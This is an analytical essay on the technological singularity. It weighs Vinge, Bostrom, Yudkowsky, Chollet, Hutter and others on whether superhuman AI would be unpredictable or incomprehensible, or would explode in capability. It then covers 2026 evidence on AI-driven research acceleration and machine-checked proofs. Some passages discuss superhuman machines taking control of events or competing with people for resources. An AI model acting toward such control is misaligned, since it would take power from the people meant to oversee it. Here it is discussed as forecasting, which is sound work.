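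Vinge distinguished this from an older idea. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had talked of ever faster technological progress approaching an "essential singularity". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Engineers would eventually be unable to cope with the complexity of their own designs, and progress would end. He thought only smarter minds would lead to the opaque wall.

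In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea to test it, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did so, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Benford, Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 1998). Vinge answered them, and a two-week email debate followed.

### Kurzweil and the position of the observer

Ray Kurzweil's version depends more on speed. His *Reinventing humanity* defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so quickly and deeply that it permanently alters human life. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, a chapter of his 2005 book, adds that growth will remain finite but look almost vertical, and that history will seem to rupture, at least to "unenhanced biological humanity". Kurzweil expects other people to merge with their machines. Smith, a blogger for The Times of Israel, quotes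 his later prediction that this will eventually expand human intelligence "millions-fold". People who merged would presumably be able to follow what was happening.

An exponential curve never becomes vertical. If technology doubles in power every year, it grows roughly a thousandfold in any ten years, whether they start in 2025 or in 2035. A particular date can therefore be special only because of something about the observer, such as how much change a person can absorb in a year. But if the limit is one person's ability to absorb everything new, people passed it long ago, because nobody can read all the new research. In the 1998 comments, Alexander Chislenko said that for most people the singularity had already arrived in this sense. He preferred the term "concept horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands.

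Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that nobody would ever reach the horizon (*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney, Hanson, Sullivan and colleagues, 1998). He reasoned that people who become more intelligent can see further ahead, so the incomprehensible part of the future keeps retreating. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might see it that way. But he thought the change might be as large as the one from an embryo to a child, and that it would be odd to describe that as an embryo seeing further. The horizon doesn't retreat for people who stay as they are.

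### Foreseeing and following

Vinge's word "unknowable" covers limits on both prediction and comprehension, but people can reach either limit without the other. Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing what caused them. Meteorologists understand how storms form but can't predict where one will be in two months. Michael Nielsen, who later wrote the essay on science beyond individual understanding, was one of Hanson's thirteen commentators. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and added that people can understand something they can't predict.

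The argument for both limits has two premises:

1. Minds far beyond any person will drive events.
2. A weaker mind can neither foresee nor follow what a much stronger one does.

Nielsen doubted the first, because intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that people don't use, and large parts of human life would then stay as predictable as before. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but he feared that some second-rate and third-rate superhumans would remain on Earth with everyone else.

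The philosopher Max More argued that even a brilliant machine would need money, physical experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford also expected superhuman minds to depend on everyone else for physical power, but Vinge thought they would soon build their own infrastructure. These objections are better reasons to think superhuman minds might take control slowly than to think they never would. If machines needed thirty years to gain the cooperation of the world's companies, they could still control events after that.

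### Predicting a stronger mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He called this a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, not just that we have little of it now. If that were true, there would be no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which actions would help.

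Bostrom's *track hypothesis* is that people will build the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology will then give it great power to make the world fit those values, so the world will settle into whatever state satisfies them best. Suppose a machine's goal were to make as many park benches as possible. Anyone who knew that goal could predict that it would make a great many benches, even though no one could foresee how it would turn distant planets into them.

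Yudkowsky has made a similar point about chess. Only a player as good as Deep Blue could predict its moves, but even a weak player can predict that a much stronger one will win. Chess federations rate players so that someone with a lead of d points should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A spectator needs only the two ratings to work this out. To predict the game itself, the spectator would have to guess every move. Someone with an even chance of guessing each of the winner's 40 moves would get them all right about once in a trillion games. As the winner's lead grows, the result becomes easier to predict, even though the moves may become harder to guess.

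This works because everyone knows that both players want to win and what counts as winning. A spectator could predict very little from the ratings without knowing the aim of the game, or from the aim without knowing which of two superhuman players was stronger. Bostrom's forecast also depends on knowing the goal, and he accepted that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values its makers never intended. Even if people knew the goal, they might be unable to calculate what would satisfy it. For example, nobody knows how matter would be arranged in a universe with as much pleasure as possible, or what living there would be like.

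Physics allows some forecasts that don't depend on anyone's goals. One of Nielsen's examples is that even the cleverest machine probably can't send a message faster than light. People can also discover new limits like this in advance. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen admitted that such limits are little help in predicting future politics or economics, which people forecast badly even in their own society.

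Hal Finney, a participant in the email debate, used the comparison with insects to argue against Vinge. A butterfly knows nothing about human life, but its instinct to fly away from large animals helps protect it from people who want to catch it. Fleas and cockroaches do so well around people that their instincts must contain a reasonable model of the few human habits that affect them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour. However, insects got their instincts through natural selection, as countless insects with worse ones died. People facing a new kind of mind would have no such history, and might not get many chances to learn.

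Hanson saw "no sharp horizon" ahead, only the usual uncertainty about what might happen, perhaps somewhat greater. Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but retreated to the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In *Singularity*, a message to the same email list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. The milder claim is easier to believe, but it no longer describes an opaque wall.

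### Following a stronger mind

People might fail to predict a machine's discoveries but still understand them afterward. To argue that people couldn't understand them even then, Vinge distinguished two forms of superhuman intelligence. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like a person's that runs much faster, while *strong superhumanity* is a mind of a different kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life.

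Hanson questioned the analogy's assumption that minds form a single scale, on which each mind is incomprehensible to those far enough below it. He argued that goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language, so they can learn about things their ancestors never encountered. If abstract thought is a threshold that people have already crossed, a smarter mind could explain its ideas to them, though perhaps slowly. Hanson pointed out that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

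Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, thought that all undamaged people and any other thinking beings could comprehend the same things, much as Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers. Sullivan compared the difference between a person and a superhuman mind to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be more like that between a wristwatch and a computer, and he saw no reason to believe in anything that far above us. But he accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold. People would struggle to understand such ideas even if all they lacked was memory.

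Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had also come to find another picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but has extraordinarily good intuition. Beneath it, a huge number of unconscious processes would sort and connect information. People already work a little like this when they recognise a face without knowing how. We might understand each decision such a mind made and still be unable to follow the reasons for it. This resembles Nielsen's distinction between what a scientific fact means and what justifies it.

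The comparison with animals can't settle whether there is a second threshold above the human one. Dogs and goldfish show that a mind can be too limited to understand another, but not that humans will be too limited to understand a more advanced mind. A creature below a threshold would also be badly placed to notice it. Hanson's argument shifts the burden of proof onto those who expect another threshold, but doesn't rule one out.

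### The objection that nobody understands everything now

A different reply is that people already live with something much like a comprehension limit. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, an essay on whether AI would be smarter than people or just faster, distinguishes two things people call intelligence. One is a person's IQ, which hardly changes over a lifetime. The other is the knowledge and skill of the scientific community, which keeps growing because each new instrument or method helps many scientists at once. The essay predicts that a self-improving AI would resemble the second, like a scientific community that runs faster.

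The essay's example is a robot whose brain contains the equivalent of 100,000 very able people, all connected and running 100 times faster than biological humans. The essayist would call that a "hyperhuman intellect". But given enough centuries, those people could have understood anything it understood. Already, nobody can understand everything that scientists know. On this view, AI would speed up discoveries that people would have made anyway.

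Sullivan had made much the same point about existing technology. He had heard that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, so companies were already producing things too complex for any one member to understand. In terms of superhuman achievements, he wrote, the singularity had "happened already". Hanson added that groups manage systems too complex for any individual, so he rejected Vinge's view that progress would end without superhuman minds.

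These examples show that "no one person understands it all" is a poor definition of the wall, because it is already true. But they don't show that superhuman minds would change nothing. Today someone normally understands each part of a Boeing 747. If a wing cracks, the airline can find an engineer who knows about metal fatigue and can explain it to others. If a machine were as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, its designs might have parts that no engineer could ever understand. Those parts would be like aspirin before 1971, when nobody knew how it worked, except that no later researcher could find the explanation.

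The essayist denies that such a difference is possible. A machine would be beyond people in this way only if no group of intelligent humans could simulate it, however fast they worked, and the essayist says scientists can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. This is true, but people can do so without understanding the result, whether one person does all the work or a million people share it. The essayist also argues that everything an AI thinks of will descend in a direct line from human ideas. That wouldn't guarantee that people could follow it, just as fish can't follow human ideas even though humans descend from fish.

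Distributed understanding could also break down because of the volume of research alone, without any difference in kind. The imagined robot would do 100,000 × 100 = 10 million years of research each calendar year, slightly more than the world's 8.9 million researchers did in 2018. If people can learn a result in a tenth of the time it took to find, following each year of the robot's work would take a million years of study, which would occupy about one researcher in nine full time. With ten such robots, there would be too few researchers to keep up, and many results would go unlearned even though somebody could learn any one of them.

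"Given enough centuries" doesn't account for this difficulty, because the machines would keep working while people tried to catch up. People could reduce the work by studying only the important results or by asking the machines for simpler explanations. The minimum number of people needed therefore depends on how much of the machines' output matters and how well the machines teach. The argument about dogs doesn't help answer either of these practical questions.

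### An explosion from inside and outside

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), asks how such an acceleration would look to insiders, the software minds taking part in it, and to outsiders, the ordinary people watching. He quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that shows how much their experiences could differ. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AIs do the research, each doubling still takes two years of their time, but outsiders see each one arrive sooner than the last because the AIs think faster after every doubling.

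| Doublings of speed | Years that pass outside | Years that pass inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 8 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 20 |

Outsiders would see computer speed approach infinity toward the end of the fourth year, although Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent it from getting there. Insiders would see computers double in speed every two years, as people did for decades. Hutter asks whether anyone inside can feel an explosion if everything around them speeds up equally. They would notice a difference if they looked outside, where after ten doublings a day would last almost three years of their time.

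Hutter considers two cases for outsiders. In an outward explosion, the machines turn more and more matter into computers, and people have to compete with them for resources or flee. In an inward explosion, the machines keep to a fixed amount of matter and make it compute more efficiently. People could record what happened inside and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. If the insiders ran at a steady 100 times human speed, a year's recording would take a century to watch. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and people could measure only broad physical properties such as heat. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence, and from a safe distance it might look to them like a black hole.

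Much of this is due to the insiders' speed, so it would happen even if they were no more intelligent than people. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Hutter on Singularity* notes that Hutter isn't sure whether a mind can be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to faster. If it can't, people could understand any short stretch of the recording but wouldn't have time to watch it all.

Hutter suggests that outsiders might also be baffled because insiders would compress their information to save memory, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. But it looks that way only to someone without the program that unpacks it, and the insiders could share that program, just as Hanson's superhumans could explain their concepts. Hutter allows that insiders might slow down and give outsiders information as fast as they could absorb it, but he expects this to last only briefly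 because a human brain has a fixed capacity. Someone who kept adding artificial parts to keep up would eventually think almost entirely with those parts and would have become an insider.

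## Whether shared knowledge speeds up or slows down an intelligence explosion

Hutter's insiders leave everyone else behind because they do their own research. I. J. Good explained why machines might do their own research too in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow. His best-known conclusion is that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", which is quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

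Good compared the machine with one clever man, but no one person designs a computer. Even the first microprocessor needed Hoff, Mazor and Faggin, who relied on people who knew how to purify silicon and etch circuits. A machine slightly better than any one engineer might still be worse at designing computers than the industry that built it.

Good's definition partly answers this, because it covers every intellectual activity. A machine that beat the best chip designer and the best chemist at their own jobs could do all the thinking work in the industry, if someone ran enough copies. The explosion would then depend on how well the copies worked together and how much the work requires besides thinking.

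### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who wrote the Keras neural network software, argued against an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He regards a brain as one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet thinks people now solve harder problems mostly because they inherit books, mathematics, computers and institutions.

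This larger system already improves itself, since people use better tools to make better tools. Yet Chollet thought science had advanced at a roughly steady pace. He judged that physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and he attributed the steady pace partly to the burden of knowledge.

In a podcast clip, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that systems can improve themselves, but said that improving one part makes another the bottleneck. He expected a superhuman AI to join civilisation's existing effort to build better AI, and thought that, like a person, it could not design its successor alone.

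Even if Chollet is right that most ability lies in shared knowledge, a better mind might still get much more out of the same knowledge, just as two students can learn very different amounts from the same library. So his argument also requires that minds are not what currently limits progress. He states this strongly, writing that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process".

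### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), going through the essay almost line by line.

Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists. He cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when you average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds where the past tells you nothing about the future, and we don't live in one of those. He used a rule for predicting coin tosses as an example. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

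(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule will learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 0.73. But it would miss the pattern in a coin that strictly alternated between heads and tails, which a person would spot at once. In an orderly world, then, some learners are more general than others. This answers the objection based on the theorem, but it doesn't show how far beyond people a learner could go.

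Chollet had also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly the same, and that Einstein's wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. He added that nobody could have concluded from the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would never walk on the Moon.

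The chimpanzee comparison shows that a better brain can matter enormously, but humans 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as the astronauts and could not build rockets. Getting to the Moon took a brain capable of building on other people's knowledge, and then thousands of years of accumulating that knowledge. Yudkowsky stresses the brain, and Chollet stresses the accumulated knowledge. Their main disagreement is whether a machine would also need a long time to build up knowledge.

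Yudkowsky thought not, because of AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind had announced two months earlier. People had accumulated knowledge of the board game Go over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. He saw no sharp distinction between this and learning to do science.

A computer can score a finished game of Go instantly, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from nearly five million games. Someone playing ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. Much of science can't be scored this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in recent tests METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found them weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models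 to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Yudkowsky used a chess game to show that one mind can beat many. Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters, and he won. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine inefficiently because speech connects them so slowly. But chess is hard to divide into separate jobs, unlike designing an aircraft. Kasparov also relied on other people's knowledge, since he had spent his life studying their games.

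On bottlenecks, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who couldn't do new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times faster. A simple formula shows what this guess assumes. If researchers spend a fraction w of their time waiting for things that faster thought can't hurry, such as computer runs, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/1,000)

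With w at 2%, research goes 48 times faster, close to Yudkowsky's figure. With w at 50%, it goes at most twice as fast, however quickly anyone thinks. Researchers with faster brains would presumably reorganise their work to wait less, as Yudkowsky expected, so w could fall below today's level, but he gave no evidence that it could fall to 2%.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that self-improving systems advance in a straight line, because the world economy has grown exponentially. But he and Chollet were measuring different things. Economic output isn't a measure of problem-solving ability, because it also rises when there are more workers and factories. Chollet was comparing the importance of discoveries, which is largely a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him that scientific progress had recently been steady, but blamed badly run human institutions, a problem he thought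 a single machine wouldn't have.

### What groups of machines could share

Yudkowsky's answer to the burden of knowledge was that machines, unlike people, can copy their knowledge. Nick Bostrom had developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term *collective superintelligence* for a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. None of its members has to be cleverer than a person. Bostrom thought such a system would do best on problems that can be split into parts.

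Human organisations are already collective intelligences of a kind, but machines would have some advantages over them. A new researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate, whereas a trained program can be running on another computer within minutes. Electronic circuits are also far faster than nerve cells, and machines could share memory directly. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program regularly pooling their databases, so that each copy had everything the others had learned in the past hour.

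In Mesoudi's model, if copying a step took a hundredth of the effort it takes in his standard case, the limit on progress would rise from about 198 steps to about 19,800. Each machine would still need room to store those steps and some way to find the relevant ones.

Sharing everything also has drawbacks. A thousand copies of one program will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They could also settle on one design too early, a danger Derex and Boyd described in fully connected groups of people. Keeping some copies apart could avoid this, but that would give up part of the benefit of a shared memory.

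James Evans, who worked on the studies of crowded fields and borrowed tools, goes further in a paper with two colleagues. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) treats the explosion as social and already under way. Evans and his colleagues see it in reasoning models that seem to debate with themselves before answering, in professionals who work with AI, and in AI agents that copy themselves and collaborate. They think what matters now is whether people can build the social institutions that such powerful intelligence will need.

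Their examples fit Bostrom's idea of a collective, but they describe only cooperation. An explosion in Good's sense also requires the group's work to make the group itself more capable. A thousand agents could work together on tax returns for years without making the next thousand agents any better.

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen described such a loop long before AI agents existed. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, he argues that technology progresses by reducing "friction", his word for whatever wastes energy or loses information. He estimates that a letter carried on horseback for a month moved information at about 0.03 bits a second, while the telegraph moved 3 and optical fibres carry billions. With less friction, people can develop and test ideas faster, which leads to still better technology.

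People also cooperate without planning to, by changing things that others use. Heylighen calls this *stigmergy* and thought the internet was nearly ideal for it. For example, a search engine can improve its results by recording which links people choose, and someone can correct a stranger's article without speaking to them. He compared these processes to learning in the brain and expected the web to become a superintelligent "global brain" for humanity.

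But faster connections help less once they carry information faster than people can absorb it. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in roughly 200 bits of text a second. The telegraph was slower than that, but a modern fibre is millions of times faster. The reader is now the bottleneck, much as Chollet would expect. The global brain can avoid this limit only if machines do most of the reading.

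### Why the curve shoots up, and what bends it

Heylighen extrapolated this acceleration to a singularity around 2040. The date comes from a *hyperbolic* curve, which, unlike an exponential one, reaches infinity at a definite time. In a July 2026 paper, Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, shows how knowledge could follow such a curve. Let v be the rate at which a society produces knowledge. If nothing gets in the way,

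dv/dt = av²

The rate v is squared because it enters the calculation twice. In a year, the society adds about v units of knowledge, and each unit raises the rate by a fraction a of its current value, v. If each unit raised the rate by a fixed amount instead, v would enter only once and growth would be exponential, even though knowledge would still help to produce knowledge. Hyperbolic growth requires each discovery to raise the rate by more than the one before.

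The solution is

v = v₀ / (1 − av₀t)

where v₀ is the rate at the start and t is the time since then. The rate becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(av₀). With v₀ = 1 and a = 0.02, that takes 50 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so Dolgonosov adds a factor for limited resources:

dv/dt = av²(1 − bv)

As v approaches 1/b, the bracket shrinks to zero and the rate stops rising. The limit represents shortages of energy, money, people and computing power, and how much waste heat the planet can shed. The table shows how long the rate would take to multiply if it initially grew by about 2% a year. In the last column, b is 0.1, so the rate can never exceed 10 times its starting value.

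| Rate compared with the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 years | 25 years | 29 years |
| 4 times | 69 years | 37.5 years | 46 years |
| 8 times | 104 years | 44 years | 62 years |
| 16 times | 139 years | 47 years | Never |

At the limit, society adds the same amount of knowledge every year, which is the steady progress that Chollet described. The limit is 1/b whatever the value of a, so researchers who built on each other's work better would reach it sooner but wouldn't raise it. To raise it, they would have to find ways around the shortages, such as cheaper energy. Yudkowsky expects clever agents to do that, and Dolgonosov allows b to change slowly as knowledge accumulates.

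Dolgonosov then subtracts a term, cv, for knowledge that people lose or stop using and for effort they waste on false or useless results. With c = 0.01 in the same example, the rate levels off at about 9.5 instead of 10. But if the rate starts below about 0.53, it falls to zero, because these losses lower it faster than new discoveries raise it. If 4bc is greater than a, which here means c is above 0.05, the rate falls to zero from any starting point. AI could raise a by producing hypotheses quickly, but it could also raise c, because people might need years to check which hypotheses are safe to act on.

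These equations show which shapes are possible but are a poor guide to dates. Dolgonosov estimated values from patent filings, but admits that the data needed for a fuller version don't exist. Small errors in the values can also move the date by years. If a were 0.016 instead of 0.02, the infinite point would be more than 62 years away instead of 50. The same caution applies to Heylighen's date of 2040.

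### Whether progress is still steady

Chollet's claim about steady progress predates today's AI systems, and two sets of figures from 2026 seem to contradict it. The first concerns *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on part of the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and at a rate of about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

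Loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. It doesn't depend on the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. AI therefore kept improving during the slow period in the loss data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI was making nearly all its progress in the later stages. Part of the recent acceleration may just be progress moving back to the stage that loss measures.

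The acceleration may also have an ordinary cause. In a LessWrong comment, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of saved-up research and a great deal of spare computing power at once. Catching up this way would produce a sharp acceleration without any help from AI.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. If so, a model can improve much more at predicting the next word than at completing whole tasks. That would be a small example of Chollet's point that speeding up one part doesn't speed up the whole.

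*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also favours him. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In these tests, most of the progress came from the text people gave the models. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs.

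The second set of figures concerns who does the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, carries out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, but it did none of the work with full autonomy. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised.

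The jump from 1% to 26% in six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI can contribute only a little to building AI. But the estimate depends on Claude rating Claude, and it measures the share of the work, not the speed of research. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, since AI also helps with most of the other work, or lower, since people still have to supervise.

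Estimates of the speed itself are less certain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Newsroom America reports that METR investigated in October and thought AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

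A doubling would still not be an explosion unless it led to further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. As an invented example, suppose each point of capability adds 10% to research labour but, because the number of computers stays the same, only 5% to total effort. If each new point is 3% harder to gain than the last, the pace rises by about 2% per point, which is Dolgonosov's equation with a = 0.02. If each new point is 7% harder, the pace falls by about 2%.

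Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power. This is evidence against the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later. He concludes that accelerating progress "could go either way". Even without it, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

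The timing of past accelerations suggests a different explanation, that companies adopted a new training method. The blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index became about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its jump. Both might simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* also found that three of four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Progress remained linear on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

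A new training method would increase a company's rate of progress once, while a feedback loop would keep increasing it. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had been improving at their faster rate for only about a year, which is too short to tell whether that rate was constant or still rising.

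## Machine-made results that people can check but may not understand

If machines take over more research, people may get results they have good reason to trust but can't explain. This happened in mathematics in 2026, when AI systems settled hundreds of open problems. Computers could often check the proofs in full before any person understood them.

Checking a result, following its steps and explaining it are different abilities. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Someone who runs a proof of this theorem through a reliable program has checked it. Someone who reads the proof can follow its steps. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the pattern always continues. Many people can follow this algebra and still wonder why adding up odd numbers gives squares.

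Someone who can explain the theorem might draw a 3-by-3 square of dots and add an L-shaped border of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 dots to make a 4-by-4 square. They could also predict what happens with cubes, where the layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks. Individual understanding (U) requires the ability to make this kind of prediction.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed enough for any map if neighbouring countries had to look different. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

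Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that they could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours and extend that colouring to the original. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't exist, so no map needs five.

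A person can follow that outline in a few minutes, but nobody could realistically do all the checks by hand. Nielsen still counted the theorem as within individual understanding, because the computer did only rote work. The mathematician William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was. He thought doubts about the proof's correctness had little to do with it. He compared these people with people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realise that they didn't really want the list.

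Thurston had once been in the position that AI is in now. As a young man he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He thought his papers had been too hard for outsiders to read, and that supplying answers had given people less reason to work out the ideas themselves. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching his methods. He probably proved fewer theorems as a result, but many more people could continue the work.

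Later mathematicians made the proof of the four-colour theorem more secure but not much easier to explain. A team cut the list of arrangements to 633 in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier completed a version for a proof checker in 2005. Half a century after Appel and Haken's proof, nobody has found one short enough to check by hand.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from basic rules of logic. Lean, the most popular among mathematicians, tests the steps with a small program called the *kernel*. The proof can come from an unreliable person or AI, because the kernel should reject any mistaken step.

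Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. The mathematician Thomas Hales led a project to formalise a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. It took about 20 years of human work and came to about 500,000 lines, according to his paper *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. That is roughly 49,000 lines an hour, about as many as one person on Hales's project averaged in two years of work. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, since AI code is often padded. People later cut one AI-written proof about spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

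Like the oracle that Deutsch imagined, a checker gives a verdict without an explanation. But people can study the proof, which contains every step, whereas the oracle would give them nothing to study.

The verdict also applies only to the statement in the file. Xena gives a flawed Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous. If someone accidentally allowed only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept Fermat's own argument for that case, although the hard part of the theorem would still be unproved.

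Something like this happened with the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 of the 290 cases that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed so. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), a post announcing a registry of checked proofs, lists hidden extra assumptions as another thing to look for.

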